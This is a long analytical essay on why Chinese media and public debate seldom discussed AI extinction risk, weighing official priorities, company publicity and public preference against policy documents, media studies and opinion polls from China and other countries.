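MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* traces the government's stated interest in AI ethics to the 2017 plan. In June 2019, a state committee of experts published eight governance principles, including fairness, privacy and shared responsibility. In the last, the committee called for continued research to "anticipate potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI", according to DigiChina. That wording is vaguer than the previous month's Beijing AI Principles, which named superintelligence. An alliance of leading technology companies and universities was drafting its own pledge at the time, and DigiChina notes that the draft included the official phrase "secure/safe and controllable".

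The committee went further in September 2021 with ethical norms that give people the right to shut down an AI system at any time and require that AI be "always under human control" (translated in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released*, 2021). Arcesati told the South China Morning Post that the norms were the government's first specification on AI ethics, after earlier high-level principles.

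The right to shut systems down is relevant to loss of control, but the norms list it beside the right to refuse an AI service, so the committee may have been thinking mainly of ordinary products. The norms include no penalties. The committee also told people not to "underestimate or exaggerate ethical risks", which a cautious editor could have taken as a reason to avoid predictions of catastrophe.

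Officials had a practical reason to promote ethics. A white paper on AI standards, excerpted by DigiChina, argued that AI could develop only if the public trusted that its benefits far outweighed its harms. On this view, discussing privacy and bias would help the industry if someone also offered a solution, but discussing extinction would help less because nobody had a convincing one.

### Did writers follow the official list?

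The table compares the official documents with the shares of concerns that Mao and Shi-Kupfer found in WeChat articles on AI ethics. The 2021 column covers only the norms' general provisions.

| Concern | 2017 plan | 2019 principles | 2021 norms | WeChat, 2014–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Legal research promised | Separate principle | Separate requirement | 18.1% |
| Privacy | Listed as a risk | Separate principle | Separate requirement | 16.5% |
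| Bias | Not on the list of risks | Named under fairness | Named | 16.1% |
| Employment | Listed; the near-term focus | Not named | Not named | 8.0% |
| Powerful AI | "Robot alienation" | Risks from "increasingly advanced AI" | Human control; right to shut down | Part of 10.3% |

The concerns in the WeChat articles do not closely match the priorities in the 2017 plan. Employment was the State Council's near-term focus but made up only 8% of the concerns, while bias, which was not on its list, made up twice that share. Employment was also more prominent on Zhihu, where private individuals wrote most of the posts, than on WeChat, where academics and organisations wrote most of them. If writers were taking their concerns from the plan, one would expect employment to be more prominent on WeChat.

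The 2019 principles fit much better, since responsibility, privacy and bias were the three largest concerns in the WeChat articles. But the articles go back to 2014, and Tencent's research institute had been introducing readers to foreign principles on similar subjects since 2017, so officials may have been responding to the discussion. The committee behind the 2021 norms said it had considered society's concerns about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness.

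Academic journals may have followed the official documents more closely, at least in their choice of subject. Most of the articles on AI ethics that Zhu found appeared in 2020, the year after the governance principles. Official interest probably made the field more attractive to scholars and editors. But it did not determine what scholars wrote, since they raised human agency more often than unemployment.

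### How official priorities spread

*Agenda setting* occurs when one group's choice of subjects affects which subjects other people treat as important. In China, this process began for AI when leaders named it a priority. Ding reports that a 2016 government plan placed AI sixth among 69 tasks for emerging industries. In 2017 the premier, Li Keqiang, mentioned AI for the first time in the government's annual work report, which officials study for signals.

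Ministries and local governments then backed the priority with targets and money. After consulting 30 leading companies about the indicators, the industry ministry issued a three-year action plan with specific benchmarks (translated by DigiChina). *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes provinces and cities competing to become national AI centres by building research parks and offering generous subsidies. Chinese companies' share of global equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017.

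Companies publicised their part in this. A firm that wanted a subsidy, a government contract or new investors had good reason to describe its products as AI. Tan complained that some organisations were deliberately exaggerating AI to gain "improper benefits".

Journalists and public accounts repeated the material. Two days after the plan came out, Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) quoted a vice minister praising it as a major step towards making China a global leader in science and technology. Chinese media seldom follow regulation closely until officials have decided, according to Sixth Tone. The first detailed reports are therefore likely to describe the official version.

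The editor of a WeChat account could fill a week with stories favourable to AI, such as a ministry's announcement, a city's new AI fund and a product launch, without being told what to write. There was no similar supply of news about extinction risk, because ministries had no programmes on it to announce and companies had no related products to sell.

Some of the push for AI came from companies and local governments. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, note that Chinese technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets. The city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the 2017 plan. When the plan appeared, flashy AI conferences were commonplace and advertisements in the Shanghai metro were promoting English lessons taught by AI, according to DigiChina's *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (2017). Robin Li of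 Baidu had been asking for a national AI project since 2015, so companies helped to set the agenda that they later publicised.

### Why WeChat resembled People's Daily Online

Coverage of AI on WeChat between 2015 and 2018 was surprisingly similar to coverage on People's Daily Online. Official guidance of public opinion could have caused the similarity, but so could company publicity or enthusiasm shared by officials, companies and writers.

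If guidance was the cause, official wording should have appeared in state media first and on WeChat afterwards. The phrase "new generation of AI" would be a useful test because the government used it in the plan's title and in later documents. Researchers could record when each WeChat account first used the phrase and whether its coverage changed after 20 July 2017. If the accounts were already as positive and as interested in the economy in 2015, the plan cannot have been the cause, although earlier guidance might have been.

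Company publicity would leave different traces, such as passages copied from press releases and surges of articles around product launches. A simple test would be to remove every account belonging to a company that sells AI. If the remaining accounts looked much less like People's Daily Online, publicity would explain much of the similarity. Companies can generate publicity on this scale without help from a propaganda department, as the many press releases in American AI coverage show.

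If enthusiasm for AI was widely shared, it should also appear among people who had nothing to sell and no need to please officials. Kuai (2025), in *Navigating the AI Hype*, interviewed 18 Chinese journalists, most of whom saw AI as a practical tool for the newsroom. They denied spreading hype and described their coverage as balanced and led by events. They may have been sincere, but journalists who had absorbed official guidance might say the same. Coverage led by events would also tend to favour launches and policies over a danger that had not yet produced any events.

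A 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, summarised by Kuai, found more anxiety about AI in British media than in Chinese and Indian media, which more often presented AI as an economic opportunity. India has nothing like China's system of daily directives to editors, so a country's media can emphasise AI's economic promise without such a system. The comparison does not show how much of this emphasis comes from company publicity and how much from shared enthusiasm, since Indian companies promote their products too.

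The state may have helped shape even sincere enthusiasm for AI. openDemocracy's *China’s AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* connects this enthusiasm with national pride and the memory of the "Century of Humiliation", when foreign powers dominated China. Chinese schools and state media teach that history, so a writer who received no official guidance about AI may still have learned from the state why technological weakness is dangerous.

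Official and company messages sometimes overlap. Lingua Sinica's *AI for Human Propaganda* describes sessions at a media forum in Zhengzhou that included people from the People's Daily, Weibo and a state-run public account. Participants treated propaganda and corporate publicity as a single subject and discussed how to make both go viral.

Official guidance probably contributed to the similarity, since the plan included an explicit instruction to publicise AI. It is unlikely to have been the only cause, given the Indian comparison and the companies' early start.

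### Alternating growth and control

Official priorities changed during the period. Singer and Sheehan argue that Chinese leaders use technology to promote growth when they feel technologically weak, and reassert control when they feel strong. From 2017 to early 2020, the government invested heavily in AI and regulated it lightly. Between 2020 and late 2022, it cracked down on technology companies. Chinese firms then dominated the world market for face recognition, and many in the party believed China had largely caught up. ChatGPT ended that confidence, and the government relaxed some of its demands to help companies catch up again.

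Three periods are a small sample for inferring a cycle. Singer and Sheehan also think the pattern has become harder to apply since early 2025, when the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek restored confidence while the economy remained weak.

This account still helps to explain why official messages did not mention extinction in either period before ChatGPT. Leaders could pursue their aims in both periods without discussing machines that people could not control. In the first period they wanted more AI, and in the second they wanted control over companies and information, with new rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

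Researchers could also test this explanation against the change of policy in 2020, but none seem to have done so. If official priorities shaped discussion, WeChat articles should have become more critical of technology companies after 2020, while mentions of extinction remained rare. Public anger over the treatment of delivery riders could have had the same effect on criticism of the companies. An increase in criticism would therefore suggest official guidance if it began when officials started attacking the companies, but not if it began earlier.

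### Official statements since 2023

Chinese officials have paid more attention to the dangers of advanced AI since ChatGPT appeared. If public discussion follows official priorities, it should have followed this change too. Singer and Sheehan describe the steps up to 2025, and DigiChina covers those of 2026:

- **October 2023:** China publishes its Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles for developing and governing AI.
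- **November 2023:** Chinese representatives attend the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain.
- **July 2024:** A major party meeting, the Third Plenum, calls for a system of AI safety supervision and regulation.
- **February 2025:** The China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, launches during the Paris AI summit.
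- **April 2025:** Xi warns the Politburo that AI could bring unprecedented risks and challenges. This was its second study session on AI, after the one in 2018, according to CSET (2025).
- **January 2026:** Xi warns of loss of control at a Politburo session on future technologies in general.
- **July 2026:** Xi refers to loss of control of AI in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

Arcesati describes the last of these as Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Xi used the term *shikong*, which is less ambiguous than "controllable". Arcesati still doubts that the speech shows China's leaders worry about AI in the way foreign safety researchers do. An essay published the day before in the party's main theory journal suggested a broader concern with preserving human judgment and power.

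Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says that while Chinese models lagged, decision-makers treated the safety of the most general AI models as a distant, low-priority concern and thought regulating applications was enough. Lu says they became more interested as Chinese companies approached the frontier, and that they also want to impress foreign audiences. If Lu is right, the silence before 2023 did not require a policy of suppressing the subject, because officials thought it had little to do with China.

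### Whether discussion followed

There seems to be no count of how often Chinese media have discussed extinction or loss of control since 2022, but the available evidence does not suggest that discussion closely followed the official statements. In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Arcesati and Creemers examined four Chinese documents, most from after ChatGPT's release. The dangers they found in them included undesirable content, threats to national security, American dominance and mass unemployment. Four texts are a small selection, but these came from officials and experts close to the state, who should have been among the first to notice a new priority.

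The policy advisers Sheehan questioned in early 2026 were also well placed to notice, but they ranked catastrophic risk far below misinformation and jobs. In March 2026, The New York Times still found high optimism among Chinese policymakers and the public.

This is only weak evidence against the official-priorities explanation. Statements on safety before 2026 were few and mostly vague, while the demand for growth was constant. In 2023 the legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled an article "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," a phrase common in party circles. Writers who followed official priorities closely would have kept writing mainly about development.

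A large increase in discussion of extinction would have been hard to interpret too, because ChatGPT had just shown people what AI could do and prominent foreign scientists were warning about it as Chinese officials began to address the subject. Experts also had some influence on officials. Singer and Sheehan report that in the years after ChatGPT, when official action on catastrophic risks was still slow, senior Chinese academics with close ties to the government were raising those risks, including loss of human control.

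Xi's speech in July 2026 could provide a better test, because its date is exact and it used a specific term. Researchers could count Chinese articles about AI that contained *shikong* in the months before and after the speech. They would have to exclude reprints, which show only that editors publish what Xi says, and look for writers who discussed the danger themselves. They would also have to allow for the effect of Kimi K3, a powerful model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced at the time of the conference.

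## Public preference as an explanation

Chinese writers may have said little about human extinction because few readers cared about it. If so, pollsters should have found little public worry about AI. Extinction should also have received little coverage in countries without Chinese censors or a plan like China's.

Posts on Zhihu, mostly by private individuals, offer a rough check on this explanation, and the results are mixed. Jobs were more prominent there than on WeChat, as the explanation predicts, but privacy hardly came up. Fears of an AI takeover were common before 2018, so at least some of the public was interested in that risk for a while.

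### Help or harm

The best evidence on the wider public comes from the World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. Gallup interviews at least 1,000 people in each country, by telephone or face to face, choosing them at random from everyone aged 15 and over, including those who never go online.

In the first round of polling, from May 2019 to January 2020, Gallup asked whether machines or robots that can think and make decisions would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (Neudert, Knuutila and Howard, 2020) reports that 59% of people in China expected mostly help and 9% expected mostly harm. The share expecting mostly harm was 47% in North America, 43% in Europe and 30% worldwide.

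Gallup asked the question again in 2021. In Eastern Asia as a whole, 57% of respondents expected AI to be mostly helpful and 13% expected it to be mostly harmful, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022). The table gives the results for selected countries.

| Country | Mostly help | Mostly harm | No opinion or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 70% | 15% | 14% |
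| Finland | 67% | 19% | 14% |
| Japan | 62% | 13% | 20% |
| Germany | 59% | 20% | 11% |
| Sweden | 58% | 14% | 28% |
| China | 56% | 13% | 28% |
| United States | 32% | 34% | not reported |

China does not stand out among these countries. South Koreans, Finns and Japanese were more optimistic, and Swedes gave almost the same answers as people in China. None of those four countries controls its media as China does, so a public can be optimistic about AI without censorship or daily directives to editors. The United States looks more unusual, so people who compare only China and the United States may wrongly conclude that China is the unusual one.

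Lloyd's Register Foundation suggests that religion explains some of the American pessimism. Among Americans who said religion was important in their daily lives, 25% expected AI to be mostly helpful, compared with 43% of other Americans. In Eastern Asia, 17% of people called religion important, compared with 58% in the United States. But even the less religious Americans were less optimistic than people in China, so religion can't fully explain the difference between the two countries.

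The share of people in China who expected harm from AI rose from 9% in 2019 to 13% in 2021. This rise may mean little, because Gallup seems to have recorded undecided answers differently in the two years. At least 12% of people in every region answered "neither" in 2019, but only 2% worldwide did in 2021.

Online polls made the Chinese public look even keener on AI. In an Ipsos survey from January 2022, 78% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, compared with 35% of Americans (Corvino and Li, *Survey*, 2024). Ipsos does not treat its online samples in China as representative, and cautioned in *New Global Poll* (2019) that samples in such countries were more urban, educated or affluent than the population. How the polls treated undecided people may matter more, though. Of the people in China who answered either "help" or "harm" in Gallup's 2021 poll, 81% chose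 "help" (56 ÷ 69), close to the Ipsos figure.

### What the question leaves out

A question about whether AI will mostly help or harm cannot show how many people believed that AI might cause extinction, because respondents answer it by weighing benefits against harms. Someone who thinks AI has a 95% chance of making everyone richer and healthier and a 5% chance of killing everyone could reasonably answer "mostly help", although a 5% chance of extinction would be an enormous risk. Many respondents to the 2021 survey on strong AI saw an existential risk and still favoured development.

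Gallup also asked only about the next 20 years, which for someone interviewed in 2021 ended in 2041. Most respondents to the strong AI survey did not expect strong AI before 2050. A person who shared that expectation could fear strong AI and still answer "mostly help" without contradiction.

People may also have had different machines in mind. Lloyd's Register Foundation warns that the broad definition could be interpreted in many ways, depending on people's experience of AI. A factory worker might have thought of a robot arm, while a student might have thought of a phone assistant. The 13% in China who expected harm may have been worried about wages, fraud or privacy rather than human survival.

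An earlier survey addressed the subject more directly. In November 2017, researchers used a commercial online panel to question 738 internet users in mainland China. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement with four statements about AI's benefits averaged 3.90, and agreement with four about its risks averaged 3.22. Two of the risk statements were that AI would threaten human society and that it would challenge the continuity of human society.

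An optimist could easily agree with the other two statements, that AI would affect future generations and change living standards. If respondents gave those two an average of 4, the two alarming statements must have averaged about 2.4, which is mild disagreement. If all four scored about the same, respondents leaned slightly towards seeing a threat to humanity. The combined average fits both possibilities, and telling them apart would require the scores for each statement.

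### Why people might have worried little

Many Chinese people had seen their lives improve as new technology arrived. The technology writer Afra Wang, quoted in The New York Times, described a grandmother who walked five hours to get a clock so that her children could get to school on time. The grandmother now shops on her phone while delivery drones fly above her apartment. Wang wrote that, to people with memories like these, AI looks like "the next turn of a wheel that has only ever spun forward."

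China's economic gains in the 1990s were uneven. An essay in the magazine Asterisk contrasts the Pearl River Delta in the south, whose economy grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001, with the industrial northeast. In the Tiexi district of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers had lost their jobs by the late 1990s. If rising living standards made people optimistic about AI, people who grew up in Tiexi should be less optimistic than people of the same age from the delta. A survey that recorded where people grew up could test this.

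Optimism about AI also does not require rapid growth. Japan's economy had grown slowly since the early 1990s, and Finland and Sweden had been rich for decades, but people in all three countries were at least as hopeful as people in China.

Trust in the government is another possible reason. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes how Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and detaining the people responsible. According to Newtalk's *紐時：中國對AI末日論存疑 認為是發展國家的強大力量* (2026), a Taiwanese account of the same report, many people in China find it almost unthinkable that the Communist Party could lose control of a technology. During the pandemic, after all, officials sealed off whole cities and tracked hundreds of millions of people.

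Such trust predates the pandemic, which can only have strengthened it from 2020 onwards. After AlphaGo's success, Zhang Wenqiang of Fudan University joked about unplugging a robot that misbehaved. Unplugging works only if someone notices the danger in time and can reach the machine, and the Chinese government could not switch off a system in California. But people who had not thought about these difficulties could sincerely believe that the danger was under control.

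AI also often seemed too clumsy to be frightening. People whose smart speakers could not understand a simple request had little reason to worry about more advanced AI. A popular joke changes the last character of *rengong zhineng* ("artificial intelligence") to make *rengong zhizhang* ("artificial stupidity"). (*Zhizhang* is a crude word for a person with an intellectual disability.) Mockery of AI's failures also drew a huge audience on Weibo.

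The World Risk Poll contains a hint of the same attitude. In 2021, no more than 45% of people in any country said they would feel safe in a car without a human driver. Since 56% of people in China expected AI to mostly help the country, at least 11% expected this but did not say they would feel safe in such a car.

The clumsiness of AI products could also help explain why takeover fears faded on Zhihu after 2017. AlphaGo impressed people in 2016 and 2017, but the products they then encountered at home and at work were much less capable than AlphaGo was at Go. This is only a guess, since nobody has compared the posts with people's experience of such products. Text studies are also likely to miss mockery of these products, because posts making fun of a chatbot seldom include the phrase "AI ethics".

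People can mock current AI and still fear future AI. But mockery makes that fear less likely to come up in conversation, so it may explain the low salience of the risk better than it explains any disbelief in it.

### Whether people answered honestly

Survey answers are poor evidence of public preference if people are afraid to answer honestly. The Chinese government promotes AI, so saying it would "mostly help" was the safer answer. Pollsters in China also face restrictions. Gallup could not ask its questions about discrimination in China, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, though it could ask about AI.

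Nervous respondents might say they have no opinion. In 2021, 28% of people in China gave no opinion or said they didn't know, more than in Japan or South Korea but the same as in Sweden. If half of that 28% were secretly pessimistic, the share in China expecting harm would be 27%, still below the American 34%. This calculation does not account for people who answered "help" but believed "harm". About a seventh of all respondents would have had to do that, in addition to the silent pessimists, for "harm" to equal "help".

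A later survey suggests that some Chinese people are willing to give sensitive answers. When Corvino and Li asked students in 2024 which AI risks concerned them most, surveillance or loss of privacy came first. This answer was sensitive because the state is the country's largest user of surveillance technology, and the students had already given their WeChat IDs to receive payment. Students who were willing to admit this worry could probably also have admitted to worrying about extinction, which was politically safer.

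### How far the state shaped preferences

People can also honestly give opinions they learned from the state. If television and newspapers made people optimistic by publicising AI's benefits, public preference would partly result from opinion guidance, so it would not be a separate explanation.

The 2017 survey of 738 internet users tested whether media use was linked to attitudes. The researchers asked how often people followed AI on television, in newspapers, on WeChat and on Weibo. They controlled for age, income, emotions and other characteristics.

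People who followed AI more often on television or WeChat saw more benefits in it, while people who read more about it in newspapers saw fewer. Weibo use made no clear difference to the benefits people saw. None of the four media was clearly related to how risky people thought AI was.

The researchers attributed the positive links to the government's influence over the media. They suggested that newspapers had the opposite effect because their articles encouraged more critical thought. However, the party controls both television and newspapers, so official messages alone seem unlikely to have pushed their audiences in opposite directions. People who were already sceptical may have preferred newspapers.

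The links were also modest, with media use accounting for an extra 3.7% of the variation in how beneficial people thought AI was. Perceived risk depended much more on whether people thought AI would affect them personally, which fits the idea that people worry most about nearby dangers. But some of this link comes from how the questions were worded. One of the three statements about personal effects was that AI would affect the respondent's safety, and anyone who agreed was already describing a possible risk.

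This evidence does not rule out state influence. A survey of this kind can detect differences between heavy and light television viewers, but not an effect shared by everyone. Schoolbooks, slogans and entertainment could have made the whole population more favourable to technology, whichever outlets people later chose.

Asterisk gives an example of how official language might do this. For decades the state described market reform and new technology as unstoppable, and told people to seize the opportunities. In 2019 a leading state newspaper warned that "when the era discards you, it will not even say goodbye." openDemocracy also links Chinese attitudes to a conviction that nobody can resist technological progress.

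People who believe someone will build strong AI anyway may say little about extinction even if they fear it. Arguing about whether to build it seems pointless to them, while learning to use AI at least helps them keep their own jobs.

### Newspapers in other countries

If Chinese controls and priorities were the main reason for positive, business-focused coverage of AI, newspapers without those pressures should have covered it very differently.

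In *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) studied 399 articles that mentioned artificial intelligence, published in five daily newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018. They sampled the articles in proportion to how much each paper had published each year, and most of the original pool came from The New York Times. Three trained coders recorded each article's main topic, its other topics and any risks or benefits it mentioned.

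| Main topic | Number of articles |
|---|---|
| Business and economy | 143 |
| Science and technology | 96 |
| Politics and policy | 49 |
| Threats | 34 |
| Ethics | 25 |

Business was the main topic of over a third of the American articles and came up in two-thirds of them. Journalists cited people from companies in 65% of the articles and scientists in 29%. Business articles were especially likely to mention only AI's benefits. American reporters, who had no propaganda department instructing them, therefore also treated AI largely as a business story and relied heavily on companies as sources.

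The risks that American newspapers mentioned most often were also familiar: the technology's shortcomings, lost jobs and privacy. Journalists usually wrote about threats to human existence in vague terms, and were more specific about misuse, job losses and privacy problems.

An earlier study by Fast and Horvitz covered 30 years of The New York Times. According to Chuan and colleagues, it found that coverage of AI was generally optimistic, with growing concern about AI's negative effects in recent years. Optimism about AI was therefore normal even in a newspaper that was free to publish warnings.

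The much larger American sample that Imbrie and colleagues searched suggests how rarely articles about AI mentioned extinction. They included the phrase "existential risk" in their killer robots frame, which they found 480 times in 125,567 articles. Even if every use was in a different article, the frame appeared in under 0.4% of them. Their search missed many relevant articles, but doubling the figure would still leave it below 1%, and much of the frame concerned weapons rather than extinction.

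Unlike Chinese outlets, American newspapers mentioned AI's risks almost as often as its benefits. Chuan and colleagues found at least one risk in 48% of the articles and at least one benefit in 53%. Threats were the main topic of 34 articles, or about 9%. The large study of WeChat and People's Daily Online found strongly positive coverage with little criticism.

The methods exaggerate this contrast. An American article with one sentence about job losses would count as mentioning a risk, but the topic model in the Chinese study would have given such a sentence almost no weight. A fair comparison would require coding about 400 Chinese newspaper articles by the American rules. Some of the gap would probably remain, because it is so wide.

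Comparisons between countries are stronger when they use similar methods in each. In *AI anxiety?*, Wang, Downey and Yang ran topic models on nine newspapers from Britain, China and India between 2011 and 2022. They found both hopeful and frightening stories about AI, and concluded that debates largely reflected national priorities, hopes and fears. According to Kuai's summary, the study found more anxiety in British media than in Chinese or Indian media. A later study, *Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI*, added American newspapers and found that British and American papers focused on risks such as job loss.

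The similarity between China and India suggests that people in fast-growing economies may see AI mainly as an opportunity. But in the 2021 World Risk Poll, people in Southern Asia, most of whom live in India, were about evenly divided on whether AI would help or harm. Indian newspapers may have been more optimistic than their readers, so newspaper coverage is not a reliable guide to public preference.

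"National priorities" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the priorities of a government, an industry or a population. It is hard to tell from a study of newspapers whose priorities appear in print.

General Chinese coverage of AI emphasized business and rarely mentioned extinction, but American newspapers did the same, so neither pattern needs an explanation specific to China. The shortage of criticism of any kind in Chinese coverage does need one. Public preference could explain it, since editors have less reason to print warnings for a hopeful audience, but so could censorship and official priorities.

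### Students in 2024

In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua University and Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. They recruited the students through online forums open only to those currently enrolled. 80% of respondents agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society, and 7% disagreed.

The students also ranked AI risks by level of concern. When Corvino and Li combined all the rankings, surveillance came first, misinformation second and existential risk third, ahead of political tension, wealth inequality and bias. Existential risk received the second-most first-choice rankings.

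Yet only 17% agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 64% disagreed. The students also ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics.

These answers are less contradictory than they look, because students had to rank the AI risks against one another. Someone who thought none of them serious still had to put something near the top. Some students may also have worried more about extinction than bias because it would be so much worse, even if they thought it unlikely. Unemployment was not among the options Corvino and Li report. If it had been included, it might have pushed existential risk further down the ranking.

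American adults in a 2023 survey also ranked AI last among causes of extinction. But in a separate American poll, 44% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause extinction. We can therefore infer little about how much people worry about AI from the fact that they worry more about nuclear war.

Existential risk ranked third in the student survey, above inequality and bias, but this is not good evidence of how it would have ranked in earlier years, such as 2018. By April 2024, ChatGPT had been successful for over a year, and Chinese representatives had discussed AI safety at Bletchley Park. The students were also much better placed than most people to hear about existential risk.

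The low figure of 17% also cannot be applied to earlier years. It does not necessarily show a fall in concern from the 2021 survey, in which 68% saw an existential risk. That survey asked about strong AI, which respondents could call dangerous without expecting it to exist. In 2024, only half of the students thought AI would ever become more intelligent than humans.

### The 2026 debate on Chinese optimism

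In March 2026, The New York Times reported on a KPMG survey in which 69% of people in China and 35% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. The reporter, Vivian Wang, gave several reasons for the difference: driverless taxis operated in more than a dozen Chinese cities, medical chatbots helped people avoid hospital queues, and most leading chatbots were free. A Shanghai professor said people found AI interesting and useful.

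Some parents let their children play with AI toys because they thought the government would not allow harmful ones. Wang also noted that censors had removed posts about self-driving car crashes, and that China does not allow independent trade unions, which elsewhere have been among the loudest critics of AI. If such posts are removed, people's belief that self-driving cars are safe depends partly on censorship, even when it is sincere.

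An essay in Asterisk questions whether the polls measure optimism. It describes a "last bus" mentality, the anthropologist Xiang Biao's term for the fear that anyone who misses the current opportunity will be left behind for good. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. In 2026, thousands queued outside technology companies to have engineers install an AI agent called OpenClaw. People who do these things out of fear may still tell a pollster that AI is beneficial.

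This criticism also applies to the World Risk Poll. An answer of "mostly help" could mean that someone was looking forward to AI or thought the country would suffer if it missed out. A better questionnaire would have separate questions on whether people wanted AI to advance, whether they thought anyone could stop it, and what they feared would happen if they did not use it.

Not everyone in China is publicly optimistic about AI. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, describes Chinese sceptics who complain about hype and wasted resources and worry about jobs and safety.

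By September 2026, the argument also involved relations between China and the United States. Several American AI executives had called for slower development on safety grounds. One of them, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, also argued that democracies should keep their lead over authoritarian countries, partly by refusing to sell China powerful chips. Newtalk reports that people in China saw the safety warnings as an excuse to hold their country back.

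The World Risk Poll recorded Chinese optimism about AI in 2019, but the reasons for that optimism may be different in 2026. Between 2014 and 2022, people in China could not ask a free chatbot for medical advice, and for most of that time they knew AI from news feeds, face scans and smart speakers. They also had less reason to see warnings about extinction as American policy. Hawking, who spoke to the Beijing conference in 2017, was a British physicist with no control over chip sales, and the United States did not restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China until 2022.
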